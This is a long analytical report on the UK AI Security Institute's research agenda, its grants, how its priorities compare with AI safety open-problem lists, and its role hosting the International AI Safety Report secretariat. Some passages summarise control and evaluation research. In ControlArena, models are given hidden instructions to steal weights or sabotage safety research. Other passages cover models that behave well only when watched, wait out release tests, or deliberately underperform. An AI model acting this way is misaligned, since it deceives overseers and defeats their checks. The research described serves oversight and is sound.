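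Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a developer can download a tool and never run it, and an automated system can download the same one repeatedly. A bank or power company would probably also keep its own tools private, so the method is weakest for the critical services that worry the Institute most. The method may work better as an early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar was published in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

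The study also contributed to a trial with the government's financial authorities, for which Stein tracked tools that let agents make transactions. One fear is that many agents built on a few similar models could cause a bank run by withdrawing their users' money at the same moment. Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far.

The evidence on jobs is much thinner. In February 2026 the Institute published a pilot study, done alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. The study is a reasonable start, but it does not measure economic instability, which is the risk in the agenda. If AI halves the time a report takes, the employer might ask for twice as many reports or employ half as many people to write them, and a trial of individual tasks can't show which.

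Companies now take part in this work too. A May 2026 partnership with Microsoft covers societal resilience research, and the ElevenLabs agreement includes the social effects of artificial voices.

### The systemic safety grants

The Institute also funded outside research on "systemic AI safety", which means making the institutions and services around AI safer, as well as the models. In October 2024 it invited researchers from universities, industry and civil society to apply for up to £200,000 each. On 3 April 2025, seven weeks after changing its name, it announced 20 awards under the title "Strengthening AI resilience". Together they were worth no more than £4 million, compared with £27 million for the Alignment Project.

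There is little public evidence of what the funding achieved. Between the awards and late October 2026, the Institute published no blog posts reporting the projects' results or announcing a second round. Some of the researchers may have published papers on their own, and the Institute may have received reports that it didn't release. But a programme meant to build up a field should normally produce a public list of findings. The Alignment Project, by comparison, has its own website.

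The scheme seems to have been replaced by the Challenge Fund, which techUK says began the month before the awards. In July 2025 AISI told anyone working on AI's societal risks to apply to the fund, where they had to compete with people working on safeguards, control and alignment. Companies had been eligible for the old scheme but could not apply to the new one.

### Did the theme shrink?

The Institute's published research on this theme grew. Its bias studies of early 2024 were two small exercises within a longer blog post, while its persuasion work was the subject of a full paper in *Science*. Counting blog posts understates the growth, because the Institute's list has none on the experiments with debaters and canvassers, which produced probably its most striking result about people.

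The range of subjects narrowed, though less than the critics expected in February 2025. Of the subjects Birtwistle had worried about, jobs entered the agenda three months later, though research on them has been limited. The environment appears neither in the agenda's list of societal risks nor in the July 2025 statement. Inequality remains only in the team's plan to study which groups are most at risk from AI and why.

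Bias is the only subject the government openly moved elsewhere, when Kyle pointed to other DSIT programmes. Burnham has since abolished DSIT, so Kyle's assurance now depends on whichever departments took over its work.

The Institute has justified its choices by pointing to the scale of the harm and to what only a government can do. In the July 2025 statement, it argued that the greatest risks of new technologies usually come from how people deploy them, and that government should study questions others might neglect. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, which features former staff member Peter Wallich, likewise says the new name reflects a focus on larger-scale risks and resilience against them.

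However, scale is a weak reason for leaving out bias. Stein points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model spreads to every agent built on it. Similarly, a model that marks down certain job applicants would do so at every employer that used it, and no single employer would see enough cases to notice.

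## The agenda compared with open-problem lists from safety researchers

Like the Institute's agenda of May 2025, open-problem lists from AI safety researchers mostly leave out bias. Researchers publish these lists of unanswered questions in the hope that others will take them up. Comparing the agenda with the lists shows which of the Institute's choices were unusual and which were common in the field.

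An open-problem list covers the work a whole field needs to do, while the agenda describes what one organisation plans to do. If a list omits a problem, its authors probably thought it unimportant or outside their subject, but the Institute may leave a problem off its agenda because it thinks somebody else is better placed to work on it.

### Who wrote the lists

The oldest of the lists is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three other researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It sets out five problems that machine learning researchers could start experimenting on straight away. All five concern accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or disable its own vision so that it couldn't find any mess.

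Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised and extended that list, also for machine learning researchers. Two of its four authors had worked on the earlier list. The paper lists four problems: making models robust, monitoring them, aligning them, and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyber attacks.

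Two longer lists appeared in 2024. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 questions, each roughly enough work for a thesis. It is mainly for junior researchers and newcomers to the field. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) is for technical researchers and funders. It covers the tools governments need to govern AI, such as ways to check what a company has trained, and leaves out work that makes AI systems themselves safer.

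Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025, a month before the Institute's agenda. The paper divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. It covers only harms large enough to damage humanity significantly.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted it from existing frameworks, one of them from Anthropic, and revised it after comments from the participants. Anthropic had also recommended research directions in January 2025. A second conference in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that July.

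### Twelve problems in eight documents

"Yes" means a document presents the problem as a research subject in its own right in its abstract, contents list, headings or summary. "Part" means the authors bring it in only as a tool, an example or one piece of a wider problem. "Out" means they mention it and set it aside. A dash means none of these applies. The table shows how prominent a problem is, so a dash doesn't prove that the authors never discuss it. Dashes are the weakest evidence for Google DeepMind, because that column is based on a one-paragraph abstract.

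| Problem | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | Google DeepMind, April 2025 | AI Security Institute, May 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing what models can do | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
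| Monitoring and control of models in use | – | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards against attack | Out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Cyber, biological or chemical misuse | Out | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Interpretability | Out | Part | Yes | – | Part | Part | – | – |
| Verifying how others build and use AI | – | Part | Part | Yes | – | – | Part | Part |
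| Governing computing power | – | – | Part | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Fairness and bias | Out | Out | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fraud, abuse images and other crime | Out | Part | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Manipulation of users and emotional harm | – | Part | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | Out | Part | Yes | – | – | Part | Part | – |

Anwar and colleagues treat governance as a single challenge, which counts as "Part" for both verification and computing power.

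### Where they agree

The Institute covers seven of the twelve problems as separate subjects. The other documents agree most on the problems in the first five rows, and the agenda's strands on cyber misuse, dual-use science, evaluations, safeguards, control and alignment are all in those rows.

This agreement arises partly because the 2025 Singapore Consensus drew on frameworks from the Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and on both of the 2024 lists. The Consensus's resemblance to the agenda is therefore not independent evidence that the Institute chose well.

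The Institute's agenda matches Google DeepMind's most closely on models that turn out to be misaligned. The company's researchers propose training the model well, then limiting and monitoring it in case the training failed. The Institute's control team works on the limits and monitoring. It has released an early version of ControlArena, a set of test environments that imitate the code and infrastructure of a leading developer. Researchers give a model an ordinary job and a hidden instruction to cause harm, such as stealing the model's weights or sabotaging safety research, and see whether the controls stop it.

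Another shared worry is that a model might behave well only while someone is watching. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this in 2021 to Volkswagen's cars, which evaded emissions monitors, and to simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they detected a test. In its 2025 agenda, the AI Security Institute planned tests for three versions of the problem: a model that misbehaves too rarely for testers to catch, one that waits to misbehave until it sees evidence that the date of the release tests has passed, and one that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. By July 2026, the 2026 Singapore Consensus called behaviour that undermines testing a major challenge in practice.

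They also warned that developers were using AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so people might struggle to check that oversight. The Institute's directors raised the same concern with Burnham four months later.

### What the agenda left out

Two groups see the same difficulty in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, but draw different conclusions. Anwar and colleagues make interpretability one of their 18 challenges and divide it into 11 problems. Two of these are the difficulty of scaling up methods for interpreting a model's internal features and the difficulty of scaling up methods for tracing the circuits that produce its behaviour. They conclude that the field needs better tools.

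In the longer account of the Institute's plans, its alignment team also wrote that it was unclear whether interpretability would scale far enough to give a sufficient understanding of advanced models. It therefore gave interpretability researchers the narrower job of finding situations that would make a model behave badly, which they could do without explaining the whole network. Elsewhere in the agenda, the Institute planned to use simple probes, which read signals from inside a model, to detect deception, and to compare them with methods that use only the model's written output.

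The Institute's approach makes sense for a team that needs evidence for safety cases, because an answer to a narrow question could be useful sooner. But answering it may require the general understanding that Anwar and colleagues want, in which case the Institute would depend on others having done the broader work.

The omission of computing power is harder to understand. If two governments agreed to limit how much computing power a company could use to train a model, each would need to know where the other's advanced chips were and what they were calculating, preferably without seeing secret code. Reuel and colleagues list the technical problems this raises: confirming where chips are, recognising what kind of work they are doing, making hardware that resists tampering, and enforcing limits through the hardware itself. They admit that many such tools are speculative, and that governments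 could use hardware monitoring to watch legitimate users of the same chips.

One of the Institute's three routes to influence was building international support for standards and protocols, but none of its research strands covered how to check compliance. This gap matters more now that Burnham wants independent checks on developers in his proposed international compact. Rival governments would probably want proof of compliance, while a voluntary standard can rely on companies' own reports.

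Reuel and colleagues also treat outside access to models as a technical problem. The 2025 Singapore Consensus calls for secure infrastructure that would allow thorough testing without exposing a company's intellectual property or the model to theft. The agenda has no strand on this, although the Institute depends on access more than most researchers do. Better technology would not have overcome the White House's objections in September 2026, but it could weaken the argument that outside testing risks exposing a model's secrets.

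The Institute was in line with most of these researchers when it omitted bias, so fairness is a smaller gap than the criticism in 2025 suggested. Of the seven lists, only the one by Anwar and colleagues treats bias as a research subject of its own. Amodei and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness, but left it to others. This doesn't settle whether the Institute was right to omit bias, because a public body answers to people who may care more about discrimination than technical researchers do.

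Anwar and colleagues also ask whose values developers should build into models and how to handle conflicts between those values. The agenda avoids this question by focusing on honesty, which people with different values can all want from an AI system. Reuel and colleagues include the environmental effects of AI, a subject that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had noticed was missing.

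### What the Institute added

Crime was a minor subject on the earlier lists. Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned that future models might produce videos of child exploitation or suggest ways to evade the law, but only as examples of abilities that developers should look for. The Institute gave criminal misuse its own strand and added abuse images as an emerging area.

By 2026 the international list had moved in the same direction, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes priorities on child safety and image-based abuse. It describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that are easy to remove from a model. It recommends shared filters to keep abuse material out of training data, and methods for removing a model's ability to "undress" people in photographs so that further training does not restore it. If the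 science is mature, the Institute could do more good by persuading developers to use existing methods than by inventing new ones.

Emotional bonds with AI follow a similar pattern. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues asked how people should respond if many came to spend most of their time with "compelling bots" instead of other humans. They treated this as a question about human values and proposed no experiments. Anwar and colleagues listed manipulation and overreliance. The Institute went further by naming one-sided emotional bonds as a danger to measure in studies with people.

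The 2026 Singapore contributors made mental health a priority too. They propose trials in which a company releases a model gradually and tracks its effects on users' mental health, as drug developers do in clinical trials. They also want monitoring to identify vulnerable users. The trials could follow people for much longer than the Institute's usual experiments, which last minutes, and show whether heavy use causes harm or whether people who are already struggling use chatbots more.

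### Four explanations for the gaps

The Institute's rule for choosing subjects only partly explains its agenda. The rule favours severe risks that advanced AI makes worse and that a government body is best placed to address. Checking compliance with an international agreement fits the last condition better than almost anything in the agenda, because governments would negotiate and enforce the agreement. The rule counts somewhat against interpretability, since developers have the fullest access to their models' internals. It gives only weak support to research on criminal misuse, because the Institute admitted that it didn't yet know which crimes AI would increase.

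Secrecy clearly explains why the Institute published so little about biology and chemistry, which most of the lists cover. It can't explain why the agenda omits research on bias, since there is no obvious security reason to hide it. It might explain the omission of verification research, because governments could want to keep their methods for monitoring foreign chips private. But the Institute named dual-use science while withholding the details, so one might expect a similar one-line entry for other secret work, unless that work was too sensitive to name.

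Staff backgrounds explain one of the additions well. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, took over societal research in 2024, and the new experiments on persuasion and emotional attachment suit his training. Authors' backgrounds also seem to affect what the lists cover. The two oldest, written only by machine learning researchers, set fairness aside, while Anwar and colleagues, who include the economist Anton Korinek and the law professor Lilian Edwards, cover bias, inequality and jobs.

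The same explanation doesn't work for computing power. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the government's only frontier AI researcher when Ian Hogarth arrived, co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. Jade Leung had worked on AI governance at OpenAI. People close to the Institute knew about these problems, so the Institute can't have left them out through ignorance.

Division of labour best explains two of the gaps. Kyle openly assigned bias to other programmes in his department. On interpretability, the Institute's alignment team argued that which research is most useful depends on what others are doing, and that researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test while neglecting others that matter as much. The team wanted to identify the neglected problems and thought it could draw on outside interpretability work. This is a good reason not to duplicate research in a popular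 field.

The agenda doesn't name another British body that is doing the work on computing power. The nearest partners it lists are the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and it mentions both in connection with cyber risks. None of the four explanations accounts well for this gap. A more ordinary reason may be that the Institute organised its agenda around harms and ways to make AI systems safer, and a tool for enforcing agreements between governments fits neither category.

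Crime needs a separate explanation. Kyle announced the criminal misuse team three months before the agenda came out, so the Institute was carrying out a decision a minister had already made public.

### Did ideas pass between them?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their list as an expanded version of the 2016 list, and Anwar and colleagues cite and build on both. Stephen Casper, a researcher then at MIT, worked on both of the 2024 lists and helped write both versions of the Singapore Consensus.

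The Institute doesn't name any of the lists in the text of its agenda, but it cites the 2018 paper on debate by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, which is the clearest link between an old list and the Institute's work. In 2016 Christiano and Amodei helped define "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising an AI system when checking its work properly takes too many resources to do often. Debate addresses a similar problem, and it became the alignment team's main example after Irving joined the Institute. However, the agenda doesn't show that anyone consulted the 2016 list when writing it.

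Amodei and colleagues and the AI Security Institute both wrote about exploration, but they were trying to solve different problems. Amodei and colleagues listed "safe exploration" because a robot trying out new cleaning methods might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. The Institute had almost the opposite worry, that a model might try too few things during training and so never learn the behaviour its designers want. Matching the two documents by keyword would therefore wrongly suggest a continuous line of research.

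The Institute's division of its solutions work into safeguards, control and alignment resembles Google DeepMind's approach, and Irving had worked at DeepMind. But the Institute announced its three teams on 11 March 2025, before DeepMind published its paper in April, so the division cannot have come from the published paper. Both organisations could have drawn on ideas already common among safety researchers.

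The alignment team was more explicit about its sources. It named the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano co-founded, and Bengio's Scientist AI as outside research programmes with roughly the same target as its own work on honesty. In its list of open problems, the team also referred readers to questions set by the Alignment Research Center. One is, roughly, whether surprising behaviour in a computation always has an explanation that a program can check.

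There is also evidence that the Institute has influenced researchers' lists. The 2025 Singapore Consensus names the Institute among the sources of its research proposals. Three Institute staff members, Freya Hempleman, Martin Soto and Tammy Masterson, contributed to it, though all contributors took part as individuals. The Consensus also builds on the International AI Safety Report, for which the Institute provides the secretariat.

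The Singapore committee may not have used the published agenda, which came out on 6 May, ten days after the conference. The committee had already prepared a draft for the participants. It could have added the agenda during later revisions or relied on one of the Institute's earlier publications. The Institute's influence is therefore clearer than the agenda's.

The 2026 edition makes societal resilience one of its four main areas. The Institute had given the subject its own strand a year earlier, but the promotion is weak evidence of the Institute's influence. The 2025 edition already had a section on societal resilience, the contributors attribute the change to growing numbers of incidents that prevention had failed to stop, and only one contributor, Kat Lyness, came from the Institute. The contributors also use the term more broadly. The Institute's team mostly tracks how AI spreads through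 the economy, while the Singapore contributors include preparing for failures, for example by patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

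## The Institute as secretariat of the International AI Safety Report

The Singapore scientists built on the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on what the most capable AI systems can do, how they could cause harm and how to reduce the danger. The Institute runs the report's secretariat but does not write the report. The secretariat organises the work of outside experts under an independent chair, Yoshua Bengio.

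### The mandate from Bletchley

Leading researchers disagreed about the risks discussed at the Bletchley summit, and the governments there had no common account of the evidence. The governments agreed to support a report that would provide one. According to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they wanted a clear understanding of the risks so that institutions could act in proportion to their severity and likelihood.

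The plan followed the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. Bengio has described the IPCC as the inspiration for bringing together experts from 30 nations, the EU and the UN.

The UK provided the secretariat because it had hosted the summit. The government commissioned Bengio and housed his secretariat in its new AI Safety Institute. This location was also practical because the first version was due within about six months, the Institute was already hiring researchers, and Bengio sat on its advisory board.

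The UK government first called the project the "State of the Science" report, and the secretariat's email address still contained those words in 2026. The government renamed the report the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in early 2024, and it became the International AI Safety Report in January 2025.

### How an edition comes together

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures from February 2024. Together with the 2026 edition's account of its own review, they give this sequence:

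1. Bengio decides what the edition will cover, with advice from an Expert Advisory Panel.
2. He appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
3. Outside specialists comment on early drafts.
4. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft.
5. The writers and Bengio decide which comments to accept, and the secretariat coordinates the edits that follow from the panel's.
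6. The panel sees a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Each government or international body nominates one member of the panel. Many nominees are academics or officials, but Japan chose a senior executive at Sony. The panel should meet at least twice for each edition, with Bengio as chair.

Bengio makes the final decisions on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Governments have less power here than in the IPCC, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The published editions give a slightly different account, in which the independent experts have "full discretion" as a group under Bengio's leadership, but the difference would matter only if he overruled his writers.

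When panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for a consensus, and Bengio decides if they can't find one. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has an annex called "Differing views", in which the Irish member, Ciarán Seoighe, recorded a dissent. Neither of the two full editions lists such an annex in its contents.

The writers describe disagreements among scientists separately, in the main text. In the interim edition, for example, they reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

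### The secretariat's duties and limits

The principles give the secretariat these tasks:

- managing the administration, and making sure the report is of high quality and on time
- handling the recruitment of writers and advising Bengio on whom to choose
- working with governments to form the panel, and calling its meetings
- collecting the panel's comments and coordinating the edits
- helping Bengio to find consensus among panel members
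- advising him on how to make the text suitable for policymakers

The principles limit the secretariat's power by reserving the main decisions for the chair, but they do not include a separate list of things the secretariat may not do. The only outright ban applies to the report as a whole, which must be neutral on policy and make no policy recommendations.

The secretariat can still influence the report. Its officials make many small judgements that Bengio may never see when they suggest writers to him or turn comments from about 30 governments into a list of edits. Their advice on what suits policymakers can also affect which findings readers notice first.

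These organisational rules applied only to the interim and first full editions, and the UK government planned to review them before any others. Its page about the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), was last updated in July 2025, and the only change recorded there since February 2024 is a new list of panel members. The second full edition therefore seems to have relied on rules written for the first.

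The secretariat has always included people from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. In January 2025 it had eight members from the AI Safety Institute and two from Mila. A year later it had nine from the Institute and five from Mila, and only three of the nine had worked on the previous edition.

### The editions

The interim and full editions each came out shortly before an international AI summit, in Seoul, Paris and then Delhi.

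| Edition | Published | Contributing experts | Writers | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 75 | 16 | 30 countries, EU, UN |
| First full | January 2025 | 96 | 29 | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | – | – | – |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | – | – | – |
| Second full | February 2026 | More than 100 | 33 | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD |

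The expert count includes the panel and the senior advisers. The writer count comes from the contributor lists and includes lead writers but not Bengio.

The interim edition covered harms related to bias, jobs, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, as well as cyber attacks, dangerous science and loss of control. It also had a section on technical ways to make AI systems fairer, which discussed whether fairness was achievable.

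The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, kept all these harms and added a section on open-weight models. It dropped the separate section on methods for achieving fairness but still had about eight pages on bias as a risk. Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, wrote a joint foreword 16 days before the Munich speech in which he ruled out work on bias at the Institute.

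The first full edition was partly out of date when it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced early results for o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note calling one of the results a breakthrough he had until recently thought out of reach.

That problem led to the Key Updates, shorter reports between the full editions. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), Bengio wrote that the field moved too quickly for a single yearly publication. It covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The second (Bengio, 2025) covered what companies, governments and researchers were doing to manage the risks. Bengio reported that methods for training and monitoring models had improved, but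 that it was often uncertain how well they prevented harm.

The second full edition changed the scope most, covering only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It also used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios for the years to 2030.

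The risks that remain are close to those in the Institute's own agenda of May 2025. They include criminal use of AI, manipulation, cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and threats to human autonomy. The report also has sections on building societal resilience and on jobs, though the Institute has published little on jobs.

Bengio wrote that he had made the change because rigorous analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and because a narrower report would complement other efforts, such as the UN's new scientific panel on AI. He said he did so after "extensive consultation" but did not say whom he had consulted. The Institute had stopped covering bias a year before the report did, which raises the question of whether the secretariat influenced the decision. No published evidence shows that it did, and the division of work with the UN is enough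 to explain the change.

### Which governments backed it

A government supports the report by nominating a panel member, who gives technical feedback, and the panel does not endorse any particular policy. This small commitment may help explain why China, the EU, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia have taken part since 2024. Ministers from South Korea, France and India, which hosted the three summits, also contributed forewords.

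The United States took part at first. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the American panel member for both the interim and first full editions. The July 2025 list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, so the Trump administration had a nominee on the panel at that point.

By February 2026 the United States was missing from the list of nominating nations. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29. Descriptions such as "more than 30 countries and international organisations" (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026) are correct only because they include the EU, the OECD and the UN.

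Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but had declined to support the final text. The Commerce Department did not explain why. It may have objected to something in the report, or the decision may have been part of a general withdrawal from international agreements. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

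Later that month Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Delhi summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. According to Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance*, he argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protected established companies and held back developing countries. His remarks fit the second explanation better, but they are only indirect evidence of why his government withheld its support, because he was attacking international governance and singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, not the safety report.

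The US withdrawal had little effect on the report's content. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, and many of its writers work at American universities. The political effect is greater, because the US government, which has the most influence over these companies, can now treat the report as the opinion of others.

### How independent is it?

The British state owns the report's copyright. Chris Johnson, who held Britain's seat on the panel in 2025, was chief scientific adviser at DSIT, which was then the Institute's parent department. The principles do not cover finances, including who pays the writers and what an edition costs.

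Bengio responds that the British government agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". No writer in any edition lists the Institute as an affiliation, and the chair can ignore the secretariat's advice. Sharing the secretariat with Mila also makes it less British, but does not limit Bengio's own influence.

The Institute has nevertheless helped to review the text. The secretariat, which worked inside the Institute, thanked it for comments on the interim edition. Irving, then still at the Institute, is among those thanked in the first full edition. The informal reviewers of the 2026 edition include Kobi Hackenburg and Merlin Stein, who led two of the Institute's main studies of AI and society. Such expert comment is normal, and the editions name those who gave it, but it means the Institute both helped to organise the report and advised on its substance.

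The Institute's research poses a harder problem. The Institute is one of the few public bodies that test unreleased models, so anyone reviewing the evidence on AI and cyber attacks would be expected to use its results. The people who coordinate the edits are then colleagues of the people who produced some of the evidence. The principles require openness about sources and contributors' interests, but have no special rule for research by the secretariat's host.

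In the interim edition's reference list, asterisks mark many publications by AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently so that readers can allow for the companies' interests. A similar mark for the Institute's publications would show readers how much of the argument depends on them.

Bengio also has a financial link to the Institute through the Alignment Project's grant to his non-profit, LawZero, which the Institute announced in the same month as the second full edition. The first page of contributors lists his affiliation with LawZero, but the grant gives him a reason to stay on good terms with the body hosting his secretariat. The principle on contributors' interests would justify disclosing the grant in the next edition.

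### Choosing experts and staying out of policy

The fullest outside critique was *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published in August 2024 by Pouget, Dennis and other researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other organisations. It said the project had achieved a great deal in a short time, but criticised its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate.

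The British government dealt with the last criticism by extending the mandate. It may also have hired one of the critics. The paper's second lead author was Claire Dennis, and an Institute official of that name worked in the secretariat for the January 2025 edition. The scope became narrower, although the critique had suggested broadening it.

The limited set of stakeholders has changed somewhat. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included organisations from Rwanda, Kenya and India, and the senior advisers came from countries including Brazil, Chile and China, but the writing is still done mostly in Europe and North America. Only 13 of the 29 writers of the first full edition returned for the second, so the report does not depend on one fixed group. Those who left include Emma Strubell, known for research on AI's energy use, and Deborah Raji, known for research on biased facial recognition. The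 second edition dropped both subjects, among others.

Bengio did not choose only experts who share his fear of catastrophe. Sayash Kapoor was a writer and Arvind Narayanan a senior adviser for both full editions, and they are two of the best-known sceptics of predictions that AI will soon become uncontrollable. The principles also require a breadth of views. Still, Bengio chooses the writers and settles disputes about the text, so his judgement of which views are reasonable matters more than anyone else's.

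The ban on policy recommendations frustrates readers who want to know what to do about the dangers. In an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*), Bengio described the gap between AI progress and risk management and said it was up to policymakers to respond. Speaking for himself as a researcher, he then argued that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement, which he couldn't have done in the report.

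After the January 2025 edition, Seoighe defended the arrangement in Silicon Republic's *The stakes are high*, saying that the experts' job was to set out clearly what could go wrong, so that policymakers could use the report as a guide and choose the rules themselves. The ban also helps diplomatically, because a Chinese and a European nominee can agree that a safeguard often fails without agreeing on whether the law should require a better one.

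However, the line between evidence and advice is not always clear. Each full edition has a long part on managing risk, and some press coverage of the 2026 edition described it as recommending several layers of safeguards. The claim that layered safeguards work better than single ones is scientific, but it plainly favours some policies over others. The ban prevents the writers from demanding particular laws, but it does not make their conclusions politically neutral.

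### The next edition and the UN panel

In January 2025 the UK government said that it would provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a suitable long-term international home. Bengio's role as chair was confirmed only for 2025, but both arrangements continued for the 2026 edition. The secretariat moved to the Cabinet Office with the rest of the Institute in July 2026. There does not seem to have been a public announcement of a third edition, its date or its chair. If a third edition follows the pattern of the first two, it would appear in early 2027.

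In August 2025 the UN set up a similar project, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it an AI counterpart to the IPCC, which had also inspired the safety report.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | UN, August 2025 |
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
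| Experts | More than 100, with a panel nominated by 29 countries and three international bodies | 40 members from all five UN regions |
| Latest publication | Second full edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven domains, including science, health and education, the economy, human rights and democracy, and child safety. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) also has sections on security and environmental effects.

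The UN panel therefore covers some of what the safety report dropped. Its seven domains clearly include the environment, and bias could come under human rights, but they do not name bias, privacy or copyright. The panel had not yet published anything when Bengio's team narrowed the report's scope in February 2026, so the writers could not have known whether it would cover these subjects in similar depth.

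The two projects also overlap. Both deal with security and reliability, and both argue that governments need evidence to act but may act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence. Because Bengio helps to lead both, their agreement on this point is not independent confirmation.

Moving the safety report to the UN would end the duplication and give more countries a say, but it would risk losing the focus on frontier AI that Bengio chose in 2026. It probably wouldn't make the United States easier to win back, given Kratsios's hostility to UN forums. The United States has not left those forums altogether, though. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that it sent a White House adviser to the Geneva meeting, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

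The international network of AI institutes could also host the report. The network includes the American institute, and its members know how to test models. But most of the 29 countries behind the latest edition have no such institute, so the report would need separate arrangements to keep their nominees.
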